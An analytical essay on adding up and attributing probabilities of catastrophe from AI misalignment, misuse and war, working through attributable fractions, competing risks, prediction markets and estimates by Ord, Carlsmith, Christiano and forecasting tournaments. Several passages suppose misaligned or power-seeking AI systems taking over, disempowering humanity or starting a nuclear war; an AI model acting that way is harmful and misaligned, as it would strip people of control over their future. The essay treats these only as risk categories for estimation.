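Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause, add one, and divide 1 by the result. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In an election won by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

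Two routes therefore get a responsibility of 1 each if the catastrophe needed both, and 1/2 each if either was enough. A pre-empted route gets 0. If every mixed catastrophe among the thousand futures needed all of its causes, the routes' total responsibilities are 100, 60 and 40. If each cause was enough by itself, the totals are about 82, 42 and 32, the same as under the equal split.

But responsibilities don't generally add up to 1. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to 11/6, and those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6. Anyone who needs the responsibilities to add up to 15.5% would have to rescale them.

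A share of one half can also express uncertainty about which of two causes was responsible. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Halpern defines blame as a person's expected responsibility given what they know, so if each marksman is equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Splitting a catastrophe between misuse and misalignment because nobody can tell which caused it is different from splitting it because both caused it.

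### Competing risks

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until people die or machines fail, routinely deals with pre-emption. Someone who dies in a car crash can no longer die of cancer, so statisticians call the two dangers competing risks. They distinguish the crude probability of dying of cancer, which is the chance in the world as it is, from the net probability, which is the chance if nothing else could kill the person first.

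Suppose the outcome is extinction, which can happen only once. Misuse causes it during the 2040s in 200 of 1,000 futures. Misalignment causes it in the 2070s in a quarter of the remaining 800, which is another 200. Each route has a crude probability of 20%, and these add up to the correct total of 40%.

If the 200 futures that ended early would have faced the same danger later, the net probability for misalignment is 25%. A misalignment specialist who never thinks about misuse is likely to report this figure. Adding it to the 20% for misuse gives 45%. The extra 5% consists of 50 futures in which humanity was extinct before the misaligned system could have acted.

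Competing risks also affect what a remedy achieves. In this example, preventing all misuse spares 200 futures from extinction in the 2040s, but 50 of them end in the 2070s, so only 150 survive. Preventing all misalignment saves 200. Misuse and misalignment cause the same number of extinctions, but preventing misalignment saves more futures because no other cause in the example would later end them.

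The net probability is harder to establish than the crude one. Records of the dates and causes of death don't show whether people killed in crashes would otherwise have had an ordinary risk of cancer. There is reason to think the AI risks are correlated. If the futures destroyed by misuse are mostly ones with careless governments and companies, more than a quarter of those futures would probably have had a misalignment catastrophe otherwise. Preventing misuse would then save fewer than 150 futures.

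### What removing a route would prevent

Someone choosing between remedies wants to know how many catastrophes each would prevent. We can't work this out from the thousand futures, because we know which routes played a part in each catastrophe but not whether it needed all of them. The table shows the two extremes, assuming that no other danger takes the place of a route that is removed.

| Route removed | Catastrophes prevented if every cause was necessary | Catastrophes prevented if each cause was enough |
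|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | 100 | 65 |
| Misuse alone | 60 | 25 |
| War alone | 40 | 25 |
| Sum of these three figures | 200 (129% of 155) | 115 (74% of 155) |
| All three together | 155 | 155 |

If a catastrophe needed both misuse and misalignment, removing either one would prevent it, so it counts toward both remedies. If either was enough on its own, removing only one would not prevent it, so it counts toward neither. In both cases, removing all three routes would prevent all 155 catastrophes.

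In epidemiology, an exposure's attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not occur without it. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year, 12 in 100,000 people who both smoke and drink get the disease, compared with 4 who only smoke, 3 who only drink and 1 who does neither. Without smoking, the rate among people who do both would fall from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Without drinking, it would fall from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. These fractions add up to 142% because some cases require both smoking and drinking and are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum has no upper limit, since a case can have any number of contributing causes.

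They also describe a mistake that people could easily repeat with AI. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that exposures at work accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that they left no room for another 40%. But if a case can have several causes, a large share for smoking does not limit the share for asbestos. Similarly, if misalignment plays a part in 90% of AI catastrophes, war could still play a part in 5% of them or in 80%.

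A sum below 100% can be just as misleading. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have taken attributable fractions of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors to mean that 75% of the disease has no known cause. In the table above, when each cause is enough by itself, the shares of catastrophes that each remedy alone would prevent add up to 74%. The other 26% are the 40 mixed catastrophes, each with at least two known causes.

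Causes can overlap even when the sum is exactly 100%. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people exposed to two hazards. One person falls ill from either hazard, and the other only from both together. Each hazard alone makes half of the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, just as if each person were sensitive to a different hazard. Similarly, in the thousand futures, suppose that 20 of the 35 catastrophes with exactly two routes needed both, and that each cause was enough on its own in the other 20 mixed catastrophes. Counted separately, the three remedies would prevent 115 + 40 = 155 catastrophes, which is the correct total even though more than a quarter of the catastrophes are mixed.

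#### Making the shares add up

Public health agencies often want the shares of disease assigned to different causes to total 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) discusses figures from a global study that attributed oesophageal cancer deaths to smoking, alcohol, high body weight, lack of fruit and chewing tobacco. The five shares total 115.8%, which leaves no deaths to attribute to other causes. Lee and Wu give every combination of factors its own share, much like the partition with seven catastrophe cells. If the factors are independent and multiply one another's effects, 25.4% of the deaths remain for other causes.

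They also show why a cause's share should not be mistaken for the benefit of removing it. They attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two together and the rest to neither. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, more than twice the 18.5% attributed to betel alone, because it would also prevent the deaths that need both habits.

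Another method is to remove the causes one after another and assign each one the cases that its removal prevents. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that the shares depend on the order of removal but their sum does not. Suppose governments eliminate misalignment, then misuse, then war. If every cause was necessary, these steps prevent 100, 30 and 25 catastrophes respectively. If each cause was enough, they prevent 65, 50 and 40, because a mixed catastrophe then disappears only once the last of its causes is gone.

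These are the two sets of shares from the start of the section, 10%, 3% and 2.5% in one and 6.5%, 5% and 4% in the other. There they came from opposite rankings of the routes, whereas here they come from the same programme in two different worlds. Removing a route first would therefore prevent the share it gets by being counted first only if every cause in the mixed catastrophes was necessary.

Averaging over every possible order gives about 82, 42 and 32 in both worlds. An estimator can therefore calculate the equal split without knowing whether the causes were necessary or sufficient, but for the same reason can't use it to decide which remedy to buy first. Removing misuse alone would prevent 60 catastrophes in one world and 25 in the other, although misuse has an average share of 42 in both.

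Ferguson and colleagues used such averages to divide up the risk of stroke. Ten factors can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, so they sampled 10,000 at random. Together the ten factors accounted for 88.6% of strokes, including 23.0% for high blood pressure and 19.5% for physical inactivity. They also allowed for one factor affecting another; exercise, for example, can lower blood pressure. When they counted only direct effects, the share for inactivity was 16.5%. An estimate for AI would need the same adjustment if, for example, reducing the danger of war also made companies and governments hurry less, so that they were less likely to build misaligned systems.

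### A market that splits the payout

Prediction markets have to choose a rule for assigning causes in advance, because they must eventually pay the winners. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* offers nuclear, AI, pandemic and climate as answers. To count, a disaster must kill 100,000 people or displace more than 10 million within a year. If AI sets off another disaster, the market splits the payout equally between AI and the main source of human harm, if that source is on the list.

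If a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen, half the payout would therefore go to "AI" and half to "pandemic". War is not on the list, although one commenter suggested adding it. If AI started a war with conventional weapons, "AI" would get the whole payout, but if the war turned nuclear and the bombs did most of the harm, "AI" would get only half, even though AI had played the same part in both wars. The rule also doesn't separate misuse from misalignment, because "AI" covers both intentional and accidental disasters.

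The split makes the prices hard to interpret. AI was at 13%, nuclear at 3%, pandemic at 63% and climate at 21%, so the prices added up to 100%, as they should. But 13% is the average share of the payout that traders expected "AI" to receive, not the chance that AI would play a part in the next disaster on the list. That chance would be 13% if AI never shared the payout and 26% if it always did. Another commenter suspected that the prices for AI and nuclear disasters were too low, because traders gain nothing from a correct bet on a disaster that kills them.

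Another Manifold market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has different rules. It excludes incidents in which people use AI merely as a tool, includes those that people start but AI largely leads, and cancels the bets for anything in between. An incident caused by the terrorists' agent would probably count, because they gave it a goal and left the planning to it, but one caused by a cult that used an AI model only as a research assistant would not. Cancelling the bets avoids an arbitrary choice, but it makes the price a probability conditional on no borderline case arising.

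Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* pays out on only one answer, the developer of the system "most causally responsible" for the extinction. The prices should therefore add up to at most 100%, but the prices of 13 answers came to 370%, in a market with very little trading. Several of the answers also overlap. For instance, a terrorist who modified an open-source system might fit three of them.

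### Choosing a rule for the question

For the total probability of catastrophe, any rule that counts every future once will do, so estimators can use whichever they find easiest.

Someone deciding what to spend on a remedy should ask how many catastrophes it would prevent and ignore shares. This requires estimating how often the other causes would have been enough on their own, and what would happen later in the futures the remedy saves. For a package of remedies, the useful figure for each is how many more catastrophes it prevents once the others are in place. Once misalignment is gone, removing misuse prevents another 30 catastrophes if every cause was necessary and another 50 if each was enough on its own.

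For deciding who should be punished or pay compensation, a rule that favours deliberate human acts as the cause makes more sense than one that favours the last event. Even then, the shares of responsibility need not total 100%, because English and American courts commonly hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm when each contributed a necessary part.

Assigning each catastrophe to its initiating cause suits statistics that compare many events over time, provided everyone agrees where a chain of causes starts. When people have to divide a fixed amount, such as a payout or the credit for a joint project, they can split it equally among the causes if they have no good reason to favour one.

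Specialists need to use the same rule for assigning mixed catastrophes if their figures will be added together. If each specialist claims every mixed catastrophe, their figures for the thousand futures add up to 20%. If each leaves the mixed ones to the others, the sum is 11.5%, which omits 40 catastrophes.

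## How individual authors' estimates treat overlap

The best-known estimates of AI risk are single numbers, so they contain no separate probabilities to add. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put p(doom) at around 20%, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton more recently gave 10% to 20%. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. It isn't clear from these numbers whether the three mean the same event, or how much of each estimate comes from misuse or war. Herrington's online tool includes breakdowns for prominent people, but an AI model guessed them from public statements, and those people have not endorsed them.

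When an author publishes several probability estimates, the reader has to work out what event each one describes and whether the same future could count toward more than one.

### Ord's total of 1 in 6

Ord's list in *The Precipice* covers much more than AI. Every line is the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, so the outcome and the period match throughout. Here the natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, share one line:

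| Risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
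| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Plain sum | | 19.0% |
| Total if all are independent | | 17.8% |
| Ord's own total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The plain sum is 2.3 percentage points above Ord's total, but the figures are too coarse to show whether the gap is a correction for overlap. If it is, the average existential catastrophe would involve about 1.14 of the listed risks. Rounding could also explain the gap, because "1 in 6" could stand for anything from about 15.4% to 18.2%. If Ord's unrounded estimate for AI was 9%, the plain sum would be 18.0%, which is within that range. The independence total of 17.8% is also within it.

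Ord warns that his estimates are right only to an order of magnitude and that each could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. Dividing the figure for engineered pandemics by three would lower the sum by 2.2 percentage points, nearly the whole gap. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), doubts that a factor of three is wide enough for a subject like this.

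*Critical review of The Precipice* treats Ord's estimates for individual risks as shares of his total. Of a total risk of 1 in 6, or roughly 17%, it assigns ten percentage points to AI, three to engineered pandemics, and most of the rest to the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. That would leave four points for all risks besides AI and engineered pandemics, but Ord's figures for the "unforeseen" and "other" categories alone add up to 5.3. The estimates can be shares of the total only if they are reduced to fit it, and Ord's table doesn't show how to divide the reduction among them.

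When risks are combined, cutting a large risk helps more than making the same cut to a small one, because people who survive one still have to survive the other. According to the philosopher Adam Elga, Ord notes in the book's appendix on combining risks that this effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. In one of Elga's examples, where the chance of surviving the larger risk is 80%, the advantage is about 24%. Elga calls the difference modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

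If the risks in Ord's table are independent, eliminating the 10% risk from AI lowers the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a reduction of 9.1 points rather than 10. The other 0.9 points represent cases in which another risk on the list would have destroyed humanity's future anyway. This overlap is small compared with a threefold uncertainty about the 10% estimate.

War is a clearer case of overlap. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord discusses factors that raise other risks, and the hosts report his estimate that great-power war effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The table lists only 0.1% for nuclear war, so most of war's contribution must be in other lines, for example because countries at war would develop worse pathogens or take more chances with AI. Adding a separate line of 1% for great-power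 war would count those catastrophes twice.

### What "unaligned AI" covers

In the same interview, Ord splits the 10% for AI into two steps. He estimates about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. The product is the probability of one route to catastrophe, so it can be added to the probabilities of other routes. It is less certain which catastrophes it includes.

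Aird lists five things that "unaligned AI" might mean:

- The AI system isn't trying to do what its operators want.
- It is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It does what its operators want, but they are malicious or hungry for power.
- It follows the values people believe they have, and those turn out to be the wrong ones.
- It has no goals of its own but makes the world more dangerous as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

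Ord writes mostly about the first of the five problems. *The Precipice* also mentions a slow slide into a future controlled by AI and deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, but Aird can't tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. The figure may cover all five problems. It may also cover only some, either because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, although Ord's table includes a risk with odds of 1 in a billion, or because Ord left them out despite thinking they matter.

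If Ord's 10% covers everything, adding a separate estimate for AI misuse counts misuse twice. If it covers only systems that disobey, the reader needs to add an estimate for the misuse of obedient ones. Aird suspects that none of the first four problems is more important than the other three combined. If Aird is right and Ord's 10% is for the first problem alone, the four together come to at least 20%, provided that no future involves more than one of them.

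The other lines of the table raise the same difficulty. If a cult used an obedient AI model to design a pathogen, the catastrophe would belong under engineered pandemics, but it would also belong under unaligned AI on the broadest reading of that category. "Other anthropogenic risks" includes dystopian scenarios, so a dictatorship that AI makes permanent could go there or under unaligned AI. Ord presumably assigned each scenario to a line, but a reader who doesn't know which one can't safely replace a line with another author's figure.

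In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord argues that the existential risk from climate change has fallen, because the worst paths for emissions and warming now look less likely, and that nuclear risk has risen since the invasion of Ukraine, but gives no new probabilities for either. On AI, Ord writes that the scenario at the centre of *The Precipice* doesn't directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents, but that a race between some of the world's largest companies has created pressures of its own. People still quote Ord's 1 in 10 estimate from 2020, though some of the reasoning behind it has changed.

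### Carlsmith's single route

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, leaves less room for this kind of confusion, because the estimate applies only to futures that meet six conditions by 2070:

1. People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
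3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage.
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies these probabilities. The result was about 5% in April 2021, and Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. This is the probability of a whole route to catastrophe, but a narrow one, which Carlsmith calls "a very specific type of worry".

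A reader can add to Carlsmith's estimate the probability of any existential catastrophe by 2070 that fails at least one of his six conditions, such as a war between countries over AI or a plague made with an obedient model. Some catastrophes that other authors would call misalignment also qualify, because Carlsmith counts only systems that seek power. The conditions don't depend on who deployed the system. If the terrorists' uncontrollable agent disempowered humanity, it would meet all six, so a reader would have to exclude that case from an estimate for misuse before adding that estimate.

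Carlsmith uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, so both estimate the probability of the same outcome, but over different periods. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics covers the century from 2020, so only the part of that risk that falls before 2070 could be added to Carlsmith's figure. Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI can't be added at all, because it covers many of the same futures as Carlsmith's.

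### Figures nested inside one another

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. These outcomes overlap, so adding the estimates to get 88% would count some scenarios more than once.

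Christiano also gave enough detail to break these figures into parts. The 22% consists of 15% for takeover by systems that people build and 7% for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do. Of the 20%, 11 points involve a takeover, and the other 9 are deaths without one, from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% consists of the 22%, those 9 points and 15 more for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

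| What happens | Probability | In the 22%? | In the 20%? | In the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, but most humans don't die in that time | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The rows are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The chance of takeover or mass death is 31%, which is 22% for takeover plus 9% for mass death without takeover. Adding 20% for mass death and 11% for takeover without mass death also gives 31%. Adding 22% and 20% gives 42%, which is too high because both figures include the top row. The sum of 88% counts the top row three times and the next two rows twice each.

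Christiano counts any catastrophe that involves a takeover as a takeover. A war that kills most people as part of a takeover falls under his 22%, and only wars without a takeover fall under his 9%. He divides futures mainly by what happens to people, not by who intended harm. Readers can't derive a separate probability of misuse from these figures, because terrorists might have started a takeover counted in the 22%, and the 9% combines war and terrorism.

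Some of the boundaries are loosely defined. The ten-year limit applies to the deaths but not explicitly to the takeovers, although Christiano later explained that almost all of the takeover probability falls within ten years. Christiano used "most humans die" to mean that more than half do. Humanity might recover from that, yet the whole 9% counts towards an irreversibly damaged future. If humanity recovered in a third of those cases, the 46% would be 43%. That change is small given that Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as accurate to about half a significant figure.

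One reply to Christiano listed takeover at 24%, doom at 31%, a fine outcome at 36% and "???" at 33%. These add up to 124% because doom already includes takeover. The last three figures cover all outcomes and add up to 100%.

The commenter's four numbers can be reconstructed from the reasoning behind them. The commenter set aside 33% for futures that fit none of the categories, gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and gave AI a 40% chance of taking over before anyone solved alignment, assuming that one of the two happened. Misuse then gets 10% of the remaining 67 points, or 6.7, and takeover gets 40% of the 60.3 points still left, or 24.1, for a total of 30.8%. The figures therefore fit a calculation that removes misuse before estimating takeover, so that no future counts under both. Estimating takeover first would have raised its share to 26.8% and left the total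 for doom the same.

Extinction is likewise nested within doom. In a comment on *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), Peter Wildeford gives a p(doom) of 20% to 30% and a chance of literal extinction below 5%. That leaves at least 15 percentage points for futures where people are alive but have lost control over what happens next. Another commenter had assumed that p(doom) meant extinction and was surprised that so much of it could be other outcomes.

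### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent authors often give one figure for misaligned AI and a second for other ways that AI could ruin the future. Whether the two can be added depends on how they are worded. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" at perhaps 8%. The word "other" makes the two exclusive, so the total is about 10.6% if both figures cover the same period.

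The reviewer uses the term p(doom) only for the 2.6%. Someone who compared that figure with another author's p(doom) for every kind of AI catastrophe would be using only a quarter of the reviewer's total. Unlike double counting, this mistake understates the risk, and the error can be much larger.

Adding Scott Alexander's figures could also lead to double counting. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, and uses that figure as a headline p(doom). If those systems don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees "an additional 30% chance" that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The systems might be partly misaligned or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might come first.

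The natural reading of Alexander's "additional" 30% is 30% of the remaining 80%, because the sentence starts with "if". That adds 24 percentage points to the 20% headline, for a total of 44%. If "additional" instead means 30 percentage points, the total is 50%. Both totals are more than twice the headline. The 30% also combines misalignment, misuse, concentration of power and war. This prevents double counting among them, but readers can't tell how much Alexander worries about any one of them.

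The condition also fits war poorly, because if a nuclear war destroys civilization before anyone builds an unstoppable AI, there are no "first AIs" to spare or eliminate humanity. Alexander evidently wants to include such wars, so the condition has to mean something like "if AI systems don't eliminate humanity, whether or not they ever could".

Elsewhere Alexander considers a thirty-year pause in AI development and gives a 5% chance each to bioweapons, nuclear weapons and a slow social collapse destroying humanity during the pause. The sum is 15%, but if the three are independent, the correct total is 14.3%. Adding either figure to the 44% would be a mistake, because the 44% already includes bioweapons and nuclear war, and the new figures apply only to worlds with a thirty-year pause. Alexander gives a 40% chance to a well-designed pause of any length, so the three dangers can contribute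 at most 0.4 × 15% = 6% to an overall estimate, before removing any overlap.

An estimate for concentration of power is easiest to add to one for AI takeover when the author defines takeover to exclude concentration of power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts a takeover only if misaligned systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power. This excludes a general who seizes a country with an obedient AI, so the probability of such a coup leading to permanent dictatorship can be added. Without such a definition, both estimates could include the same coup.

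#### Two routes in one chain

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, calculates the risk from a series of claims that would each make doom less likely if true. For example, AI might not advance soon, or it might never try to conquer the universe. Most of the claims are about misalignment, but one, which Robins gives a probability of 80%, is that people will enjoy peace once they have solved alignment. In the 2025 version, Robins discusses dictatorship and war between AI systems under this heading.

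Robins's result before any adjustment is 42.2%. Robins doesn't split it by route, but the percentages reproduce it exactly if the question about peace applies to every future in which AI is aligned or harmless. It then applies to about 46.6% of futures, and a fifth of those go badly, which contributes 9.3 percentage points. In another 47.5% of futures, a misaligned system wants control and researchers haven't found a way to align it. People stop it in 30% of those futures, and it spares humanity in 1% of the rest, which leaves 32.9 points. No future is in both groups, so adding the two figures to get 42.2% doesn't double count.

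The same reconstruction of the 2025 estimate gives about 18.5 percentage points for misaligned AI and 12.2 for the rest. Robins kept the chance of peace at 80% in both years, but the share for dictatorship and war fell by almost three points. Robins had become more pessimistic about misalignment, so the question of peace arose in fewer futures.

The chain also ignores any dictatorship or war that might follow after people stop a misaligned system. Robins counts all of these futures (14.2%) as "not doom". If a fifth of them ended as badly as the futures counted as doom, the total probability of doom would rise by almost three percentage points.

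Robins then averages 42.2% with the 0.88% forecast by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, giving their forecast a weight of 60%. The result is the 17.42% in the title. But the superforecasters' figure is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. It excludes a permanent dictatorship that kills few people, which counts as doom on the broad definition that Robins discusses. Even if Robins and the superforecasters agreed completely about the future, they could report different numbers, and the average would not be the probability of either event.

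## How surveys and forecasting tournaments treat overlap

Surveys and forecasting tournaments combine answers from many people, and often different people answer each question. Unlike estimates that all come from one author, their figures can therefore fail to add up because the respondents differ, even when overlap isn't the cause.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on global catastrophic risks. The experts gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill a million people by 2100, a 10% chance that they would kill a billion, and a 1% chance that they would cause human extinction. For nuclear terrorism, the figures were 15%, 1% and 0.03%. A war that kills a billion people also kills a million, so the 10% is part of the 30%. The figures for war and terrorism can overlap too, because a terrorist bomb could start a nuclear war. For superintelligent AI, Hadshar lists the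 survey's figures as 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. The experts apparently expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone, so the two figures cover almost the same futures.

### A tournament with a separate total

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published a version of the study in 2025. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. They worked in teams and explained their reasoning in writing to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 in time to pay the winners, so the organisers also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

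The organisers asked for the chance of catastrophe from each of several causes, and also from any cause. The second question makes it unnecessary to add the answers for each cause, because a participant answering it can count each future once. The table shows the superforecasters' median answers for 2100, from Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

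| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from the separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The total is about one percentage point higher than the sum for catastrophe and more than twice the sum for extinction, whereas overlap would make the sum larger than the total. If one person held all these views, more than half of their estimated extinction risk would have to come from causes not in the table.

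### Why medians do not add

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose three forecasters agree that AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens never combine in one catastrophe, but each worries mainly about a different one of the three.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear | Pathogens | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
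| C | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% |

Each forecaster's figures add up correctly, but the medians for the three causes add up to 3%, a quarter of the median total. The median doesn't depend on how high the highest answer is, and for each cause, at least one forecaster in this group gave a high answer. The means for the three causes do add up to the mean total, as long as the same people answer every question.

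The error can also run the other way. If each forecaster gave 10% to two causes and 1% to the third, but they disagreed about which cause should get the 1%, the medians could add up to 30%, although everyone's total would be 21%. A reader could easily mistake the extra 9 points for double counting.

Measuring overlap requires comparing each participant's total with the sum of that participant's separate answers. Group medians can't replace this comparison, although they would add up if every participant had the same rank on every question, because the same person would then be in the middle each time. The XPT participants' ranks were partly consistent across questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This correlation between people's opinions doesn't show whether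 the catastrophes themselves are likely to occur together.

The total also includes causes that the table leaves out, such as a conventional war, a famine caused by climate change, or a technology not yet invented. But missing causes probably don't explain the whole gap. For extinction by 2050, the superforecasters' medians were 0.03% for AI, 0.01% for nuclear weapons and 0.0014% for non-human causes, which add up to about 0.04%. Their median for the total was 0.3%. There is no figure for pathogens by 2050, but even adding all the pathogen risk up to 2100 would bring the sum to only about 0.05%. To explain the gap, unlisted causes would have to make up more than four fifths of the total, which is hard to believe.

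The figures for pathogens also come from a different survey. The organisers left these questions out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked them in a single survey afterwards. The 1.8% in the table is the sum of two medians, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. Most participants answered the later survey, but losing even a few can change the median. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters who answered the question, and 0.225% among the 78 of them whom Hadshar includes in a comparison with answers from after the tournament.

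The experts' figures are harder still to add. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median nuclear expert gave an 8% chance of a nuclear one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. These add up to 20%, which was also the median domain expert's total for all causes. Including pandemics would seem to push the sum above that total unless some catastrophes involve more than one cause. For extinction, however, 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons add up to only 3.55%, well below the median total of 6%. Neither comparison is good evidence about overlap, because each sum combines the views of two small groups. The 12% comes from 30 AI experts and the 8% from 13 nuclear experts.

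### A nuclear war started by AI

In the XPT's nuclear question, forecasters estimated the chance that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Deaths from the explosions and from a nuclear winter both counted. Indirect deaths counted only if the disaster that caused them would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before it.

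This test does not depend on who or what started the war. If a misaligned system launched the missiles and a fifth of humanity died, a forecaster should count the war under nuclear weapons and would probably count it under AI as well. Hadshar reports that teams discussing the AI questions named nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

The size of this overlap is unknown, because a separate question about the total doesn't measure how often two causes occur together. If the superforecasters' medians are treated as one person's views, the chance of a catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons or both ranges from 4%, if every AI catastrophe is also a nuclear one, to 6.13%, if none is. If a third are, it is about 5.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that participants were unsure how advanced AI would affect the risk of nuclear war. Some of them may therefore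 have raised their nuclear forecasts because of AI.

The but-for test can also leave a catastrophe out of every category, as in the earlier example of two pathogens released in the same week. If smoke from a nuclear war ruined harvests that an engineered crop disease would have ruined anyway, the famine would not count under nuclear weapons. It would not count under pathogens either if that question used the same test, but it would still count toward the total.

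Forecasters may leave out combinations even when the rules include them. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) suggests that pathogens may be most likely to cause extinction in combination with other factors, and that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly but would leave the world much less able to respond to other threats. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity in 2060 and a pandemic kills the weakened survivors in 2064. With a one-year limit, the extinction would not count under nuclear weapons. It should count under pathogens, but a forecaster who considers pandemics in isolation may overlook it. The same forecaster might well think of one disaster following another when asked about extinction from any cause. This may be another reason why the superforecasters' total for extinction is so much larger than the sum.

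### Shares that add up to more than 100%

In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters first estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% over a period of five years or less. They then estimate the chance that such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to a particular cause, and the chance that a catastrophe with that cause would kill at least 95% of people.

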